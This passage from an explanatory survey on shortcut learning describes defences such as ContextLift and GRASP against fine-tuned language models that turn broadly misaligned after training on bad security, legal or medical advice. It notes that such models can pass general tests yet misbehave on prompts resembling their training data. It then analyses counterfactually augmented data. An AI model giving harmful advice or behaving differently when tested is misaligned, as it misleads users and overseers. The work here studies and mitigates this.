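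Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. Each defence added 1,080 safety examples, and ContextLift replaced half of the generic ones with copies. They tested the models by putting a sentence about the user's situation before a broad question. For example, a user who was changing administrator passwords asked how to make a quick buck. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

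| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| With generic safety data | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| With copies that have no added context | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| With copies that have everyday contexts | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| With copies that have contexts from the fine-tuning set (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating safety examples did not help, so the improvement came from the added context. Everyday contexts, taken from ordinary chat conversations, closed about three quarters of the gap between plain copies and ContextLift. On a strict reading of the coverage assumption, they should not have helped, because they did not mention security, law or medicine. The model evidently generalised from one kind of situation to others. Incomplete coverage can therefore still help, though the theory does not guarantee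 it. Matching the domain still removed more than half of the remaining misalignment.

ContextLift also worked when only 600 of 6,000 fine-tuning examples contained bad advice. With generic safety data, the misalignment rates under a cue were 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3%. ContextLift reduced them to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%. The rule took contexts from both good and bad examples, so a company that offers fine-tuning would not need to know which of a customer's examples were harmful. On four harmless fine-tuning tasks, ContextLift lowered performance by at most 1.3 percentage points.

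ContextLift does not stop a model from learning the narrow task. When users asked for security, legal or medical advice, between 93% and 99% of the answers were still bad. Some of the remaining failures in the table are of this kind. Mai and Kaczér read all the misaligned answers and found that most gave bad advice on a problem the user had mentioned but not asked about. On prompts that could not be read as asking for such advice, the rates were 2.5%, 3.3% and 10.6%.

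The paper lists several other limits:

- The main experiments used one model, one method of fine-tuning and one proportion of safety data, and a single language model judged the answers.
- The test cues came from the same domains as the added contexts, although the sentences were different.
- The cues were statements about the user's situation. Formatting instructions and system prompts are outside the method's scope unless the fine-tuning prompts contain them, and the insecure-code data barely misaligned this model, so it was a poor test of them.
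- The rule finds only a few hundred distinct contexts in each set, and none when prompts have no introduction.
- Without a cue, ContextLift was no better than generic data on the medical set, with 6.0% of answers misaligned compared with 5.6%.

The copies also teach the model to answer as if the user had not described a situation. That is right for a question about Instagram, but a model that generalized this too broadly could ignore details that matter, as happened with some forms of consistency training. The paper reports no direct test of this.

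### Looking for attributes nobody has listed

Mai and Kaczér could find useful contexts automatically because they knew where in a prompt to look. Ravuru and Srivastava start with less. Their method, which found the MNLI shortcuts described earlier, asks a language model to read unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns. Each proposal is a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". The method then has three stages:

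1. Run each program on the training data, and keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of it.
2. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. Have GPT-4o remove the pattern and measure the effect on the classifier, as described earlier. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.

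The classifier had to be tested because correlations in the data did not always show what it relied on. In MNLI, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about 10, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

The programs can also sort training data into groups for rebalancing. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method found patterns for six of eight demographic identities without using demographic labels, but missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups labelled by people.

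Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a simple program can't express some shortcuts, such as a topic or writing style, and that an edit may change more than the pattern. Someone also has to judge whether each pattern is irrelevant to the label. For example, another pattern found in the toxicity data was derogatory language, which may be part of what makes a comment toxic.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted attribute in the model's weights instead. Their method, GRASP, applies to a common kind of fine-tuning that adds a small adjustment, ΔW, to each of several weight matrices. They reason that a malicious persona present in every example pushes the weights in the same direction each time, while a varied task such as coding pushes them in many directions. The largest single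 component of ΔW should therefore reflect the persona. GRASP fine-tunes the model once to find that component, described by two unit vectors u and v. It then starts again from the original model and removes the component from each gradient G, the matrix of changes that training would make:

G ← G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it had already learned along this direction, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it. No one has to name the attribute or write any pairs.

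Their first theorem states how well the method finds the right direction. If α is the average strength of the spurious push, μ the strength of the average task push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads evenly, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

1 − 2μ/(α√r) − a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

An overlap of 1 is perfect. If the spurious push is ten times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 0.96 with unlimited data. If the two are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, the bound is 0, so it doesn't guarantee any overlap.

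| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour: ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score: ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% right-leaning on other topics | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The first two rows count only coherent answers, and their task scores measure how well the model learned the insecure code or bad advice it was trained to produce. In the third row, the original model gave right-leaning responses 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 on financial advice, so GRASP reduced the damage from fine-tuning without reversing it.

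These are good results for a method that needs no information about the attribute. But GRASP assumes that the strongest component is the unwanted one. If the task were simple and dominant, the algorithm would remove part of it, and the bound would not reveal the error. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component first, which makes the method depend on human judgement again. They also measured misalignment with general questions, and Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can pass such tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

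Matton and colleagues' test-time averaging needs a named attribute and a list of its values, but it can check a suspected shortcut without labels. The developer edits each test input to have each value and measures the average change in the model's log-odds. The difference was 4.4 in the earlier example of romance and horror reviews, and Matton and colleagues treat a difference below 0.5 as weak. Because the average keeps the direction of each change, random sensitivity to wording should largely cancel out.

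Neither the check nor the remedy requires access to the training data. On the mathematics task, Matton and colleagues tested models they had not fine-tuned, using data in which the user's opinion was usually wrong. The models had a 0.113 chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, and averaging over the three possible opinions raised it to 0.609. On the occupation task, where the models relied less on gender, averaging raised the chance from 0.762 to 0.792.

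Editing at test time may also help with attribute values missing from the training pairs. A classifier trained only on horror and romance reviews may behave unpredictably on a documentary review, but the developer could have an editor rewrite the review as horror and as romance, then average the classifier's two predictions. This would work only if the edits preserved the reviewer's verdict and the developer already suspected that genre mattered.

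## Why edits that flip the label can teach the right features

Label-flipping edits don't require a developer to name every attribute the model should ignore, as label-preserving edits do. The editor changes only what the label depends on, so everything else in the text, including attributes nobody has thought of, appears once with each label in each edited pair.

### Asking people to reverse a review

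The best-known experiment appeared in 2019 in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, by Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University. They hired editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. The editors had to revise each review so that the opposite label was correct, keep the text coherent, and follow the instruction "Do not change any portions of the passage unnecessarily." Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. After rejecting about 2% of the revisions, the researchers had 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

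The editors found many ways to reverse a review's label. Some changed a modifier or a star rating. One changed the world of Atlantis from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic", which turned a fact into a disappointed hope. Another put scare quotes around "thriller-drama". When two editors worked on the same review, on average they both changed only a quarter of the places that either of them changed. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse the label, but not everything the label depends on.

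They built a second dataset from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. Editors rewrote one sentence of each pair to change its relation to the other, for example from agreement to contradiction.

### How "horror" loses its weight

In the earlier set of 1,000 film reviews, genre agreed with the rating 90% of the time. If an editor reverses the verdict of every review but leaves the genre alone, 450 of the 500 horror reviews in the copies are favourable, instead of 50. The originals and copies together then contain 500 reviews of each combination of genre and rating. Label-preserving edits produced the same totals, but reversing the verdict also balances every other word the editor leaves in place. When Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained linear classifiers on the original reviews, "horror" and "romantic" received large weights, and so did "will", "my", "has" and "script". Few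 developers would have listed "has" as a spurious attribute. After training on both the original and edited reviews, these words no longer predicted the rating.

Training needs both the originals and the flipped copies, because in the flipped copies alone "horror" goes with *favourable* ratings, and a classifier trained only on them learns that shortcut instead. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reach a similar conclusion without a causal model. They assume that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, since even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They prove that the practical way to remove single-word correlations from edited texts is to flip the label half the time, though the proof relies on independence assumptions that they admit human editors can't meet. In the edited IMDb reviews they examined, every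 edit had flipped the label, and the correlations looked no weaker than in the originals. Keeping each original with its flipped copy solves this, because only half of the combined texts then have a new label.

The balance can still fail if a classifier can detect which texts an editor has changed, as with the curly quotation marks in the earlier example. BERT could distinguish original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy.

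### Results on familiar and unfamiliar text

The table shows the percentage of test reviews that two of the classifiers labeled correctly. The linear one is a support vector machine (SVM) that takes weighted word counts as input.

| Training data | SVM: original reviews | SVM: revised reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
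| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, about 3,400 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. BERT's score dropped much less, perhaps because it had already learned from far more text. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use equal amounts of data. Replacing half the originals with revisions lowered scores on original reviews by less than two points and raised them on revised reviews by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT.

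Those gains overstate the benefit, since the same pool of editors wrote the training and test revisions. Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Classifiers trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT's accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points.

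These test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. When Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) balanced them in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, some of the gains shrank. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the advantage on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points in the first paper to 4.3 in the second. But training on the edited data still gave better results in all 12 of the new comparisons, so the benefit for sentiment classification seems real.

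On sentence pairs, the edits removed much of a known shortcut. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, and so couldn't compare it with the first, was right 69% of the time. When trained on a mixture of original and revised pairs, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label. BERT, which saw both sentences, scored 64.6% on pairs with a revised first sentence when trained on the mixture, up from 44.6% when trained on the same number of original pairs. Its accuracy on the original pairs fell by about four points.

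### Why a classifier uses the spurious feature at all

If words such as "clumsy" state the verdict, it isn't obvious why a classifier should give "horror" any weight. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues offer an explanation based on measurement error. Their model has a confounder U, a core feature X*, a spurious feature Z and a label Y, all of them numbers. With every coefficient set to 1, the equations are:

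X* = U + noise
Z = U + noise
Y = X* + noise

Suppose that U and the three noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. Linear regression then predicts Y from X* and Z with the weights

weight on X* = [Var(Z) Cov(X*, Y) − Cov(X*, Z) Cov(Z, Y)] / D
weight on Z = [Var(X*) Cov(Z, Y) − Cov(X*, Z) Cov(X*, Y)] / D,

where D = Var(X*) Var(Z) − Cov(X*, Z)². Both features have a variance of 2. The covariances are 1 between X* and Z, 2 between X* and Y, and 1 between Z and Y. The weight on X* is therefore (4 − 1)/3 = 1, and the weight on Z is (2 − 2)/3 = 0. Although Z is correlated with the label, it adds nothing once X* is known.

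Now suppose the classifier receives X* with measurement error of variance e. The variance of the measured feature rises to 2 + e while the covariances stay the same, so the weights become 3/(3 + 2e) and e/(3 + 2e).

| Error variance e | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.5 |

When the view of X* is blurred, Z helps because it carries information about U, which in turn carries information about X*.

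An intervention that sets X* independently of U breaks this connection. Cov(X*, Z) and Cov(Z, Y) both fall to zero, and so does the weight on Z, however large the error. If e = 1 and the new values of X* still have a variance of 2, the weight on X* is 2/3. The error still shrinks this weight, but the regression no longer uses genre to compensate.

Applying this model to text is the doubtful step, because the words of a review are observed without measurement error. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents the words imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement error. That is plausible, but they do not measure the imperfection or show that reliance on shortcuts grows with it.

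Shortcuts can also arise without measurement error. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which one input, measured exactly, determined the label. A second input agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 inputs were random. The classifier labeled every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

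The reason is that the training method favours classifiers that separate the labels with small weights. A shortcut with large input values needs only a small weight, and the classifier could memorise the exceptions to it from the random inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that training produces such a classifier under certain conditions, one of which is that the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data. If every text has a flipped copy, a shortcut based on unedited words is wrong on half of the texts, so their theorem no longer predicts that the classifier will rely on it. Flipped copies may therefore help even where the measurement-error explanation is wrong.

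### Two ways to understand an edit

On one reading, the text causes the label, because a reader judges the review by its words. The editor then intervenes on the core features, as in the model above, by finding the words that determine the label, replacing them and leaving the others alone. A second reader can check whether the new label is right, and nobody has to guess what a real author would have written. In a similar linear model, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* proves that ideal edits lead to the invariant classifier, but only if they cover all the core features.

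This reading also assumes that the new core features are unrelated to the rest of the text, which may not hold when an editor works from an existing review. Suppose editors reverse each rating exactly but express the new verdict twice as strongly as the reviewer expressed the old one. With e = 1, regression on the combined data gives Z a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.2 on the original data. The strength of the wording no longer cancels out between the two versions, and the regression uses genre to correct for the difference. Real editors may well exaggerate. An SVM trained and tested on revisions was 91.2% accurate, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals, which suggests that the revisions state their verdicts more plainly.

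On the other reading, the task is anti-causal, so the label causes the text. The confounder affects both the opinion and the genre, the opinion produces the core words, and the genre produces the spurious ones. Spurious words now get some weight even without measurement error, because the core words are imperfect evidence of the opinion. If all coefficients and variances are again 1, the weights are 0.625 on the core words and 0.125 on the spurious ones. Intervening here on the opinion itself cuts its link to the confounder, and the spurious weight returns to zero.

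The editor must then write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. This is the faithful-edit assumption again, with Y changed instead of Z, and it is much harder for the editor to meet. Someone who loved the film might have described other scenes or written twice as much. An editor who follows the instruction to avoid unnecessary changes will do neither. The instruction fits the first reading better, although star ratings on a review site fit the second. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues present both readings without choosing between them.

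### Replacing words with noise

The linear model makes a testable prediction. More error in the core feature should push a classifier towards the spurious feature and hurt it most on unfamiliar text. If the core feature already has some error, adding error to the spurious feature should have the opposite effect. With e = 1, for example, the weight on the core feature rises from 0.6 towards 2/3 and the weight on the spurious feature Z falls from 0.2 towards 0 as the error in Z grows.

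Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues treated the words that editors had changed as the core features and all other words as spurious. They replaced one group or the other with random words in the training reviews, then trained classifiers on the result. For comparison, they repeated the test with words chosen automatically, either by attention, the weight a network gives each word when it combines them, or by saliency, a measure of how strongly the output responds to a word. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when random words replaced the whole group.

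| Classifier, and who or what marked the words | Marked words replaced: IMDb | Marked words replaced: Yelp | Other words replaced: IMDb | Other words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, human editors | −11.1 | −28.4 | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| SVM, attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| SVM, saliency | −10.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −1.3 |
| BERT, human editors | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM's accuracy started at 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. (The paper's text gives the SVM's largest loss as 28.7 points, slightly more than the table shows.) With the editors' words, the SVM's results matched the prediction. Scrambling everything the editors had left unchanged lowered its accuracy by about ten points on film reviews and raised it slightly on Yelp. Accuracy also rose by almost four points on both Amazon reviews and Twitter posts. Neither automatic method produced this pattern.

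The losses in the first two columns are weak evidence for the causal account, because almost any theory predicts that a classifier will do worse if we scramble the words that state the opinion. The more distinctive prediction is that scrambling the other words will help, and BERT did not show a consistent gain. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 83.7% to about 85% with light noise but fell to 70.1% with full noise. BERT relies on word order and context, so random words may also make it worse at using the core features. That would explain the drop, but it would also mean that the test doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature for such a model.

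The paper also reports that Longformer, a model built for long texts, gained 3.9 points on Yelp after the unmarked words were scrambled, but its table shows a fall from 88.6% to 84.7%. In the experiment on sentence pairs, scrambling the unmarked words lowered accuracy on every unfamiliar test set, by between 2.3 and 5.5 points. Scrambling the marked words lowered it by between 21.3 and 31.5 points, but these pairs usually had more marked than unmarked words.

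The starting figures are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 80.0%, not 87.8%, for an SVM trained on the same 1,707 reviews. The SVM's IMDb scores in the noise test may come from the smaller validation set of 245 reviews, since each score matches a whole number of reviews out of 245. With that few reviews, chance alone can easily move a score by two points.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say a gap remains between their linear model and real text. They also note that a shortcut may keep working in a new setting. For example, the link between genre and rating in book reviews might hold for audiobooks but not for kitchen appliances. Accuracy on unfamiliar text is therefore an indirect measure of whether a classifier has stopped using a shortcut.

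Part of the benefit may come from learning which words people consider important, which doesn't require a counterfactual text. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models on film reviews to predict both the label and the words people had highlighted as evidence for it. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, improved from 79.0% to 84.6% on Yelp, and highlighting only a quarter of the reviews produced nearly all of the gain. Highlighting did not help on sentence pairs. People had highlighted 80% of the distinct words in the sentence pairs at least once, compared with 21% in the film reviews, so the highlights gave little indication of which words to ignore.

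### Whether people have to write the edits

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also tried four automatic style-transfer systems, which are meant to change a text's sentiment but keep its content. The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar text after training on about 3,400 reviews. The third row gives the best result among the four systems on each test.

| Training data | SVM: Amazon | SVM: Yelp | BERT: Amazon | BERT: Yelp |
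|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 79.3 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| Originals only | 74.5 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Originals and best automatic edits | 74.3 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

According to the paper, automatic edits "often" did better than additional original reviews, but they did so in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in its table, 6 of them on Twitter posts. Human edits did better than all four systems in every comparison.

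This shows that those systems edited poorly, but it doesn't show that the editing requires a person. They rewrote reviews one sentence at a time and truncated long sentences. An SVM trained only on one system's output classified about 41% of original reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing, so many of that system's rewrites probably didn't express the sentiment on their label.

Later automatic editors have done better, but results still depend on the quality of the edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Edits that passed a validation step raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. Word substitutions from a list raised counterfactual accuracy only to 64.1% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.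 In *Macro* (2026), one generator's edits improved a classifier on both datasets tested, while another's made it worse on both. Plyler and Chi (2025) found in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that repeated rounds of noisy automatic editing can reduce the information that spurious signals carry about the label.

The best edits may not be the smallest. *iFlip* (2026) describes one method that flips the label more reliably but also changes more of the text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately let a language model make larger changes so that the new reviews sounded natural and varied in wording. In some settings, training on these reviews worked better than training on human edits. This is surprising if an edit helps only by changing the core features and leaving everything else alone. It is easier to understand under the second reading, because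 a person with the opposite opinion would have written a different review, not the same one with a few words replaced.

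## How minimal label-flipping edits create new shortcuts

Label-flipping pairs take weight away from "horror" by balancing it across the labels, but they do the same to any unedited word that matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a 2022 paper by Nitish Joshi and He He, illustrates this with a pair of sentences. In the first, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the first. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, just as "lady" does. Training on many such pairs doesn't teach a classifier to use the number of children, so it may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

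### Editing only part of what matters

Joshi and He analyse the problem with a linear model. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features X* and the spurious features Z are lists of numbers with averages Ym and Ys, where m and s are fixed vectors of length 1. Each number varies independently around its average with a variance of 1. Since a linear classifier needs only one summary of each list, we can replace them with two scores, C = m·X* and S = s·Z:

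C = Y + noise
S = Y + noise,

where both noise terms have a variance of 1. Each score then has a total variance of 2, and every covariance among C, S and Y is 1. Least-squares regression on the original data gives C and S a weight of 1/3 each, because the two scores are equally good evidence of the label. A model that ignores S would give C a weight of 1/2.

Now suppose an editor flips every label and gives all the core features values typical of the opposite label, which changes C from Y + noise to −Y + noise. S still reflects the old label, so it correlates positively with the label in the originals and negatively in the copies. In the combined data, S has zero covariance with both the label and C. The regression therefore gives S no weight and C a weight of 1/2, which is the invariant model.

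If the editor changes only some of the core features, C splits into an edited part and an unedited part:

C₁ = aY + noise of variance a
C₂ = (1 − a)Y + noise of variance 1 − a.

Here a is the squared length of the edited part of m, which is roughly the share of the core evidence that the editor changes. Like S, C₂ now agrees with the label in the originals and disagrees with it in the copies. The regression gives both zero weight and gives C₁ a weight of 1/(1 + a).

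To compare the models, Joshi and He measure the average squared gap between each model's output and that of the invariant model, on test data where S is pure noise with a variance of 1. Without augmentation the gap is C/2 − (C + S)/3 = C/6 − S/3, and its average square is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6. With incomplete edits it is C/2 − C₁/(1 + a), and its average square is

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)).

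At a = 0.3 this comes to 0.27, compared with 0.17 without augmentation, so the edits do harm. They help once a exceeds 0.5.

Proposition 1 of the paper puts the threshold at about 0.767 instead. The proof in its appendix uses the same assumptions, with variances of 1 within each label and for S at test time, so the assumptions don't explain the difference. The last term of the error depends on the average of C × C₁, which is 2a. The proof uses a(1 + a), which omits the a(1 − a) that arises because C₁ and C₂ both follow the label. Counting correct classifications, which doesn't involve that term, also puts the threshold at 0.5.

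| Share of core evidence edited (a) | Error, calculated directly | Error by the printed formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 62.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 76.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 79.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| No augmentation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76.0% |

The mistake makes incomplete edits look worse than they are, but it doesn't change the qualitative conclusion. The choice of test data matters more. If the spurious score pointed to the wrong label in deployment instead of becoming noise, the model without augmentation would have only 50% accuracy, while the model trained on incomplete edits would still have 70.8% at a = 0.3. Incomplete edits can therefore be a good choice when a shortcut reverses, even though they are a poor one when it merely stops working.

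### Testing on other kinds of edit

To look for the effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton by type of edit. The types were replacing a few words, inserting words, deleting words, rewriting a short phrase, changing a number or quantity, and adding or removing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

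| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrase rewritten | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase rewrites | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

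Models trained on replacements or insertions did best on the type of edit they had seen and usually did worse than the baseline on other types, as the linear model predicts. Phrase rewrites were a partial exception, perhaps because they cover many different changes.

The harm is less general than this table suggests. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on replacements gave better average results than the baseline on all six tests. Training on insertions still hurt on four of them, most clearly on negation, where accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 66.8% for the baseline. The proportion of edits also matters. When only 10% of 7,000 training examples were edits, models trained on insertions matched or beat the baseline on every test. Ordinary examples show the classifier other ways a label can change, so a few narrow edits do little damage.

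They also varied the number of edit types, starting with insertions and adding one type at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources, rose as the number of types increased.

### Whether an edit is worth as much as a new example

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between editing old examples and collecting new ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the two in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa either on 1,700 original SNLI examples plus their edits, 8,300 in total, or on 8,300 unedited examples. The edited set gave no better accuracy on MNLI than the unedited set of the same size, though it did better than the 1,700 originals alone. The edits therefore helped, but no more than the same number of new examples.

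Their likely explanation is that edits repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word phrases, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. As in the linear model, a classifier learns about the features that vary in its training data, and minimal edits change few of them.

Joshi and He found that edited SNLI data had an advantage over ordinary data on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples. The classifier's pretraining also mattered. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A model that can already learn the relevant features from ordinary examples has less to gain from edits, and may learn less from edited data than it would have from ordinary data.

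Edits look better when they cost less than new questions. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, paid crowd workers to edit questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. If an edit costs a fraction r of a new question, an original with three edits costs as much as 1 + 3r new questions. They estimate that a new question might cost $0.60, while their edits cost $0.20 each, so r is 1/3 and a group of four costs as much as two new questions. A budget for 1,500 new questions would then buy 3,000 questions in groups of four.

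At that price, training on the groups improved accuracy by about 10% on questions edited by experts and by about 5% on another set. The advantage lasted until an edit cost about 60% as much as a new question. At equal cost, edited and new questions were about equally useful on two of the three test sets. But Joshi and He cite another study in which editing cost about as much per example as writing new text. At that cost, these results give little reason to choose edits for training.

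### The words editors add

Editors' word choices also create correlations. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is often to add "not". Suppose we have 1,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, 20 of which contain "not", and 1,000 in which it contradicts the first, 60 of which contain "not". If editors flip every label without adding or removing "not", the original and edited pairs together will have 80 uses of "not" under each label, and the shortcut will disappear. But if they create 200 of the new contradictions by inserting "not", and remove it from 30 of the old contradictions when flipping them, "not" will appear in 280 contradictions and only 50 of the other pairs, which makes the shortcut stronger than it was in the original data.

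| | "Not" in contradictions | "Not" in pairs that agree | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Originals and copies, "not" left alone | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Originals and copies, with the editors' changes | 280 | 50 | 85% |

Each inserted "not" changes the label of its sentence. But a classifier can learn the shortcut that "not" always means contradiction, even in sentences where it doesn't affect the label.

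Joshi and He found that negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited SNLI data than in the originals. They also used a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each MNLI pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data hurt performance on the stress test, even compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone.

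Word overlap also became a stronger cue. In the edited data, pairs in which the first sentence contained more than 90% of the second's words were more often labelled as agreeing. Joshi and He could not show that this changed the classifier's behaviour, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on a test designed to expose the shortcut.

Collecting more edits from people with the same habits doesn't remove such correlations. Gardner and colleagues detect them with the statistic

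z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times a word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were uninformative. For a word that appears with one of two labels 55% of the time, z is 1 after 100 appearances, which could easily be chance, but 10 after 10,000.

They applied the test to BoolQ questions that experts had edited. Many words in the original questions predicted the answer, but almost none did in the edited ones. For the typical word, the edits had changed the answer 43% of the time, which is close to the 50% they recommend based on their theorem. The IMDb edits described earlier were not close to that rate. This is only one comparison between two tasks, but it supports asking editors for some changes that keep the label. For example, an editor who sometimes adds "not" without creating a contradiction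 weakens the link between that word and the contradiction label.

### More innocent posts flagged as sexist

The same problem can cause social harm. In sexism detection, an editor may make a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with "people". The word "women" then appears only in the sexist version, so a classifier may learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested BERT on posts that contained gendered words or other identity terms. Training on edited data increased the share of harmless posts that it flagged as sexist from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, the share rose from 36% to 43%. The classifiers also missed fewer harmful posts (the share of sexist posts missed fell from 64% to 33%), and their overall scores improved.

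Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common sexist posts are. If 500 out of 10,000 such posts were sexist, the new classifier would catch 155 more of them, but it would also flag 1,995 more harmless posts. Some of those could be from women describing sexism they had experienced.

On HateCheck, however, a set of test sentences written to expose errors in hate-speech detectors, training on edits reduced the share of harmless sentences that BERT flagged as hateful from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that edits to identity terms tended to cause the most false alarms. Mixing them with other changes, such as added negations, reduced the false alarms. This fits the linear model, since varied edits leave less of the core evidence unedited. They also make any one word a less reliable clue.

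### Freer edits and checked labels

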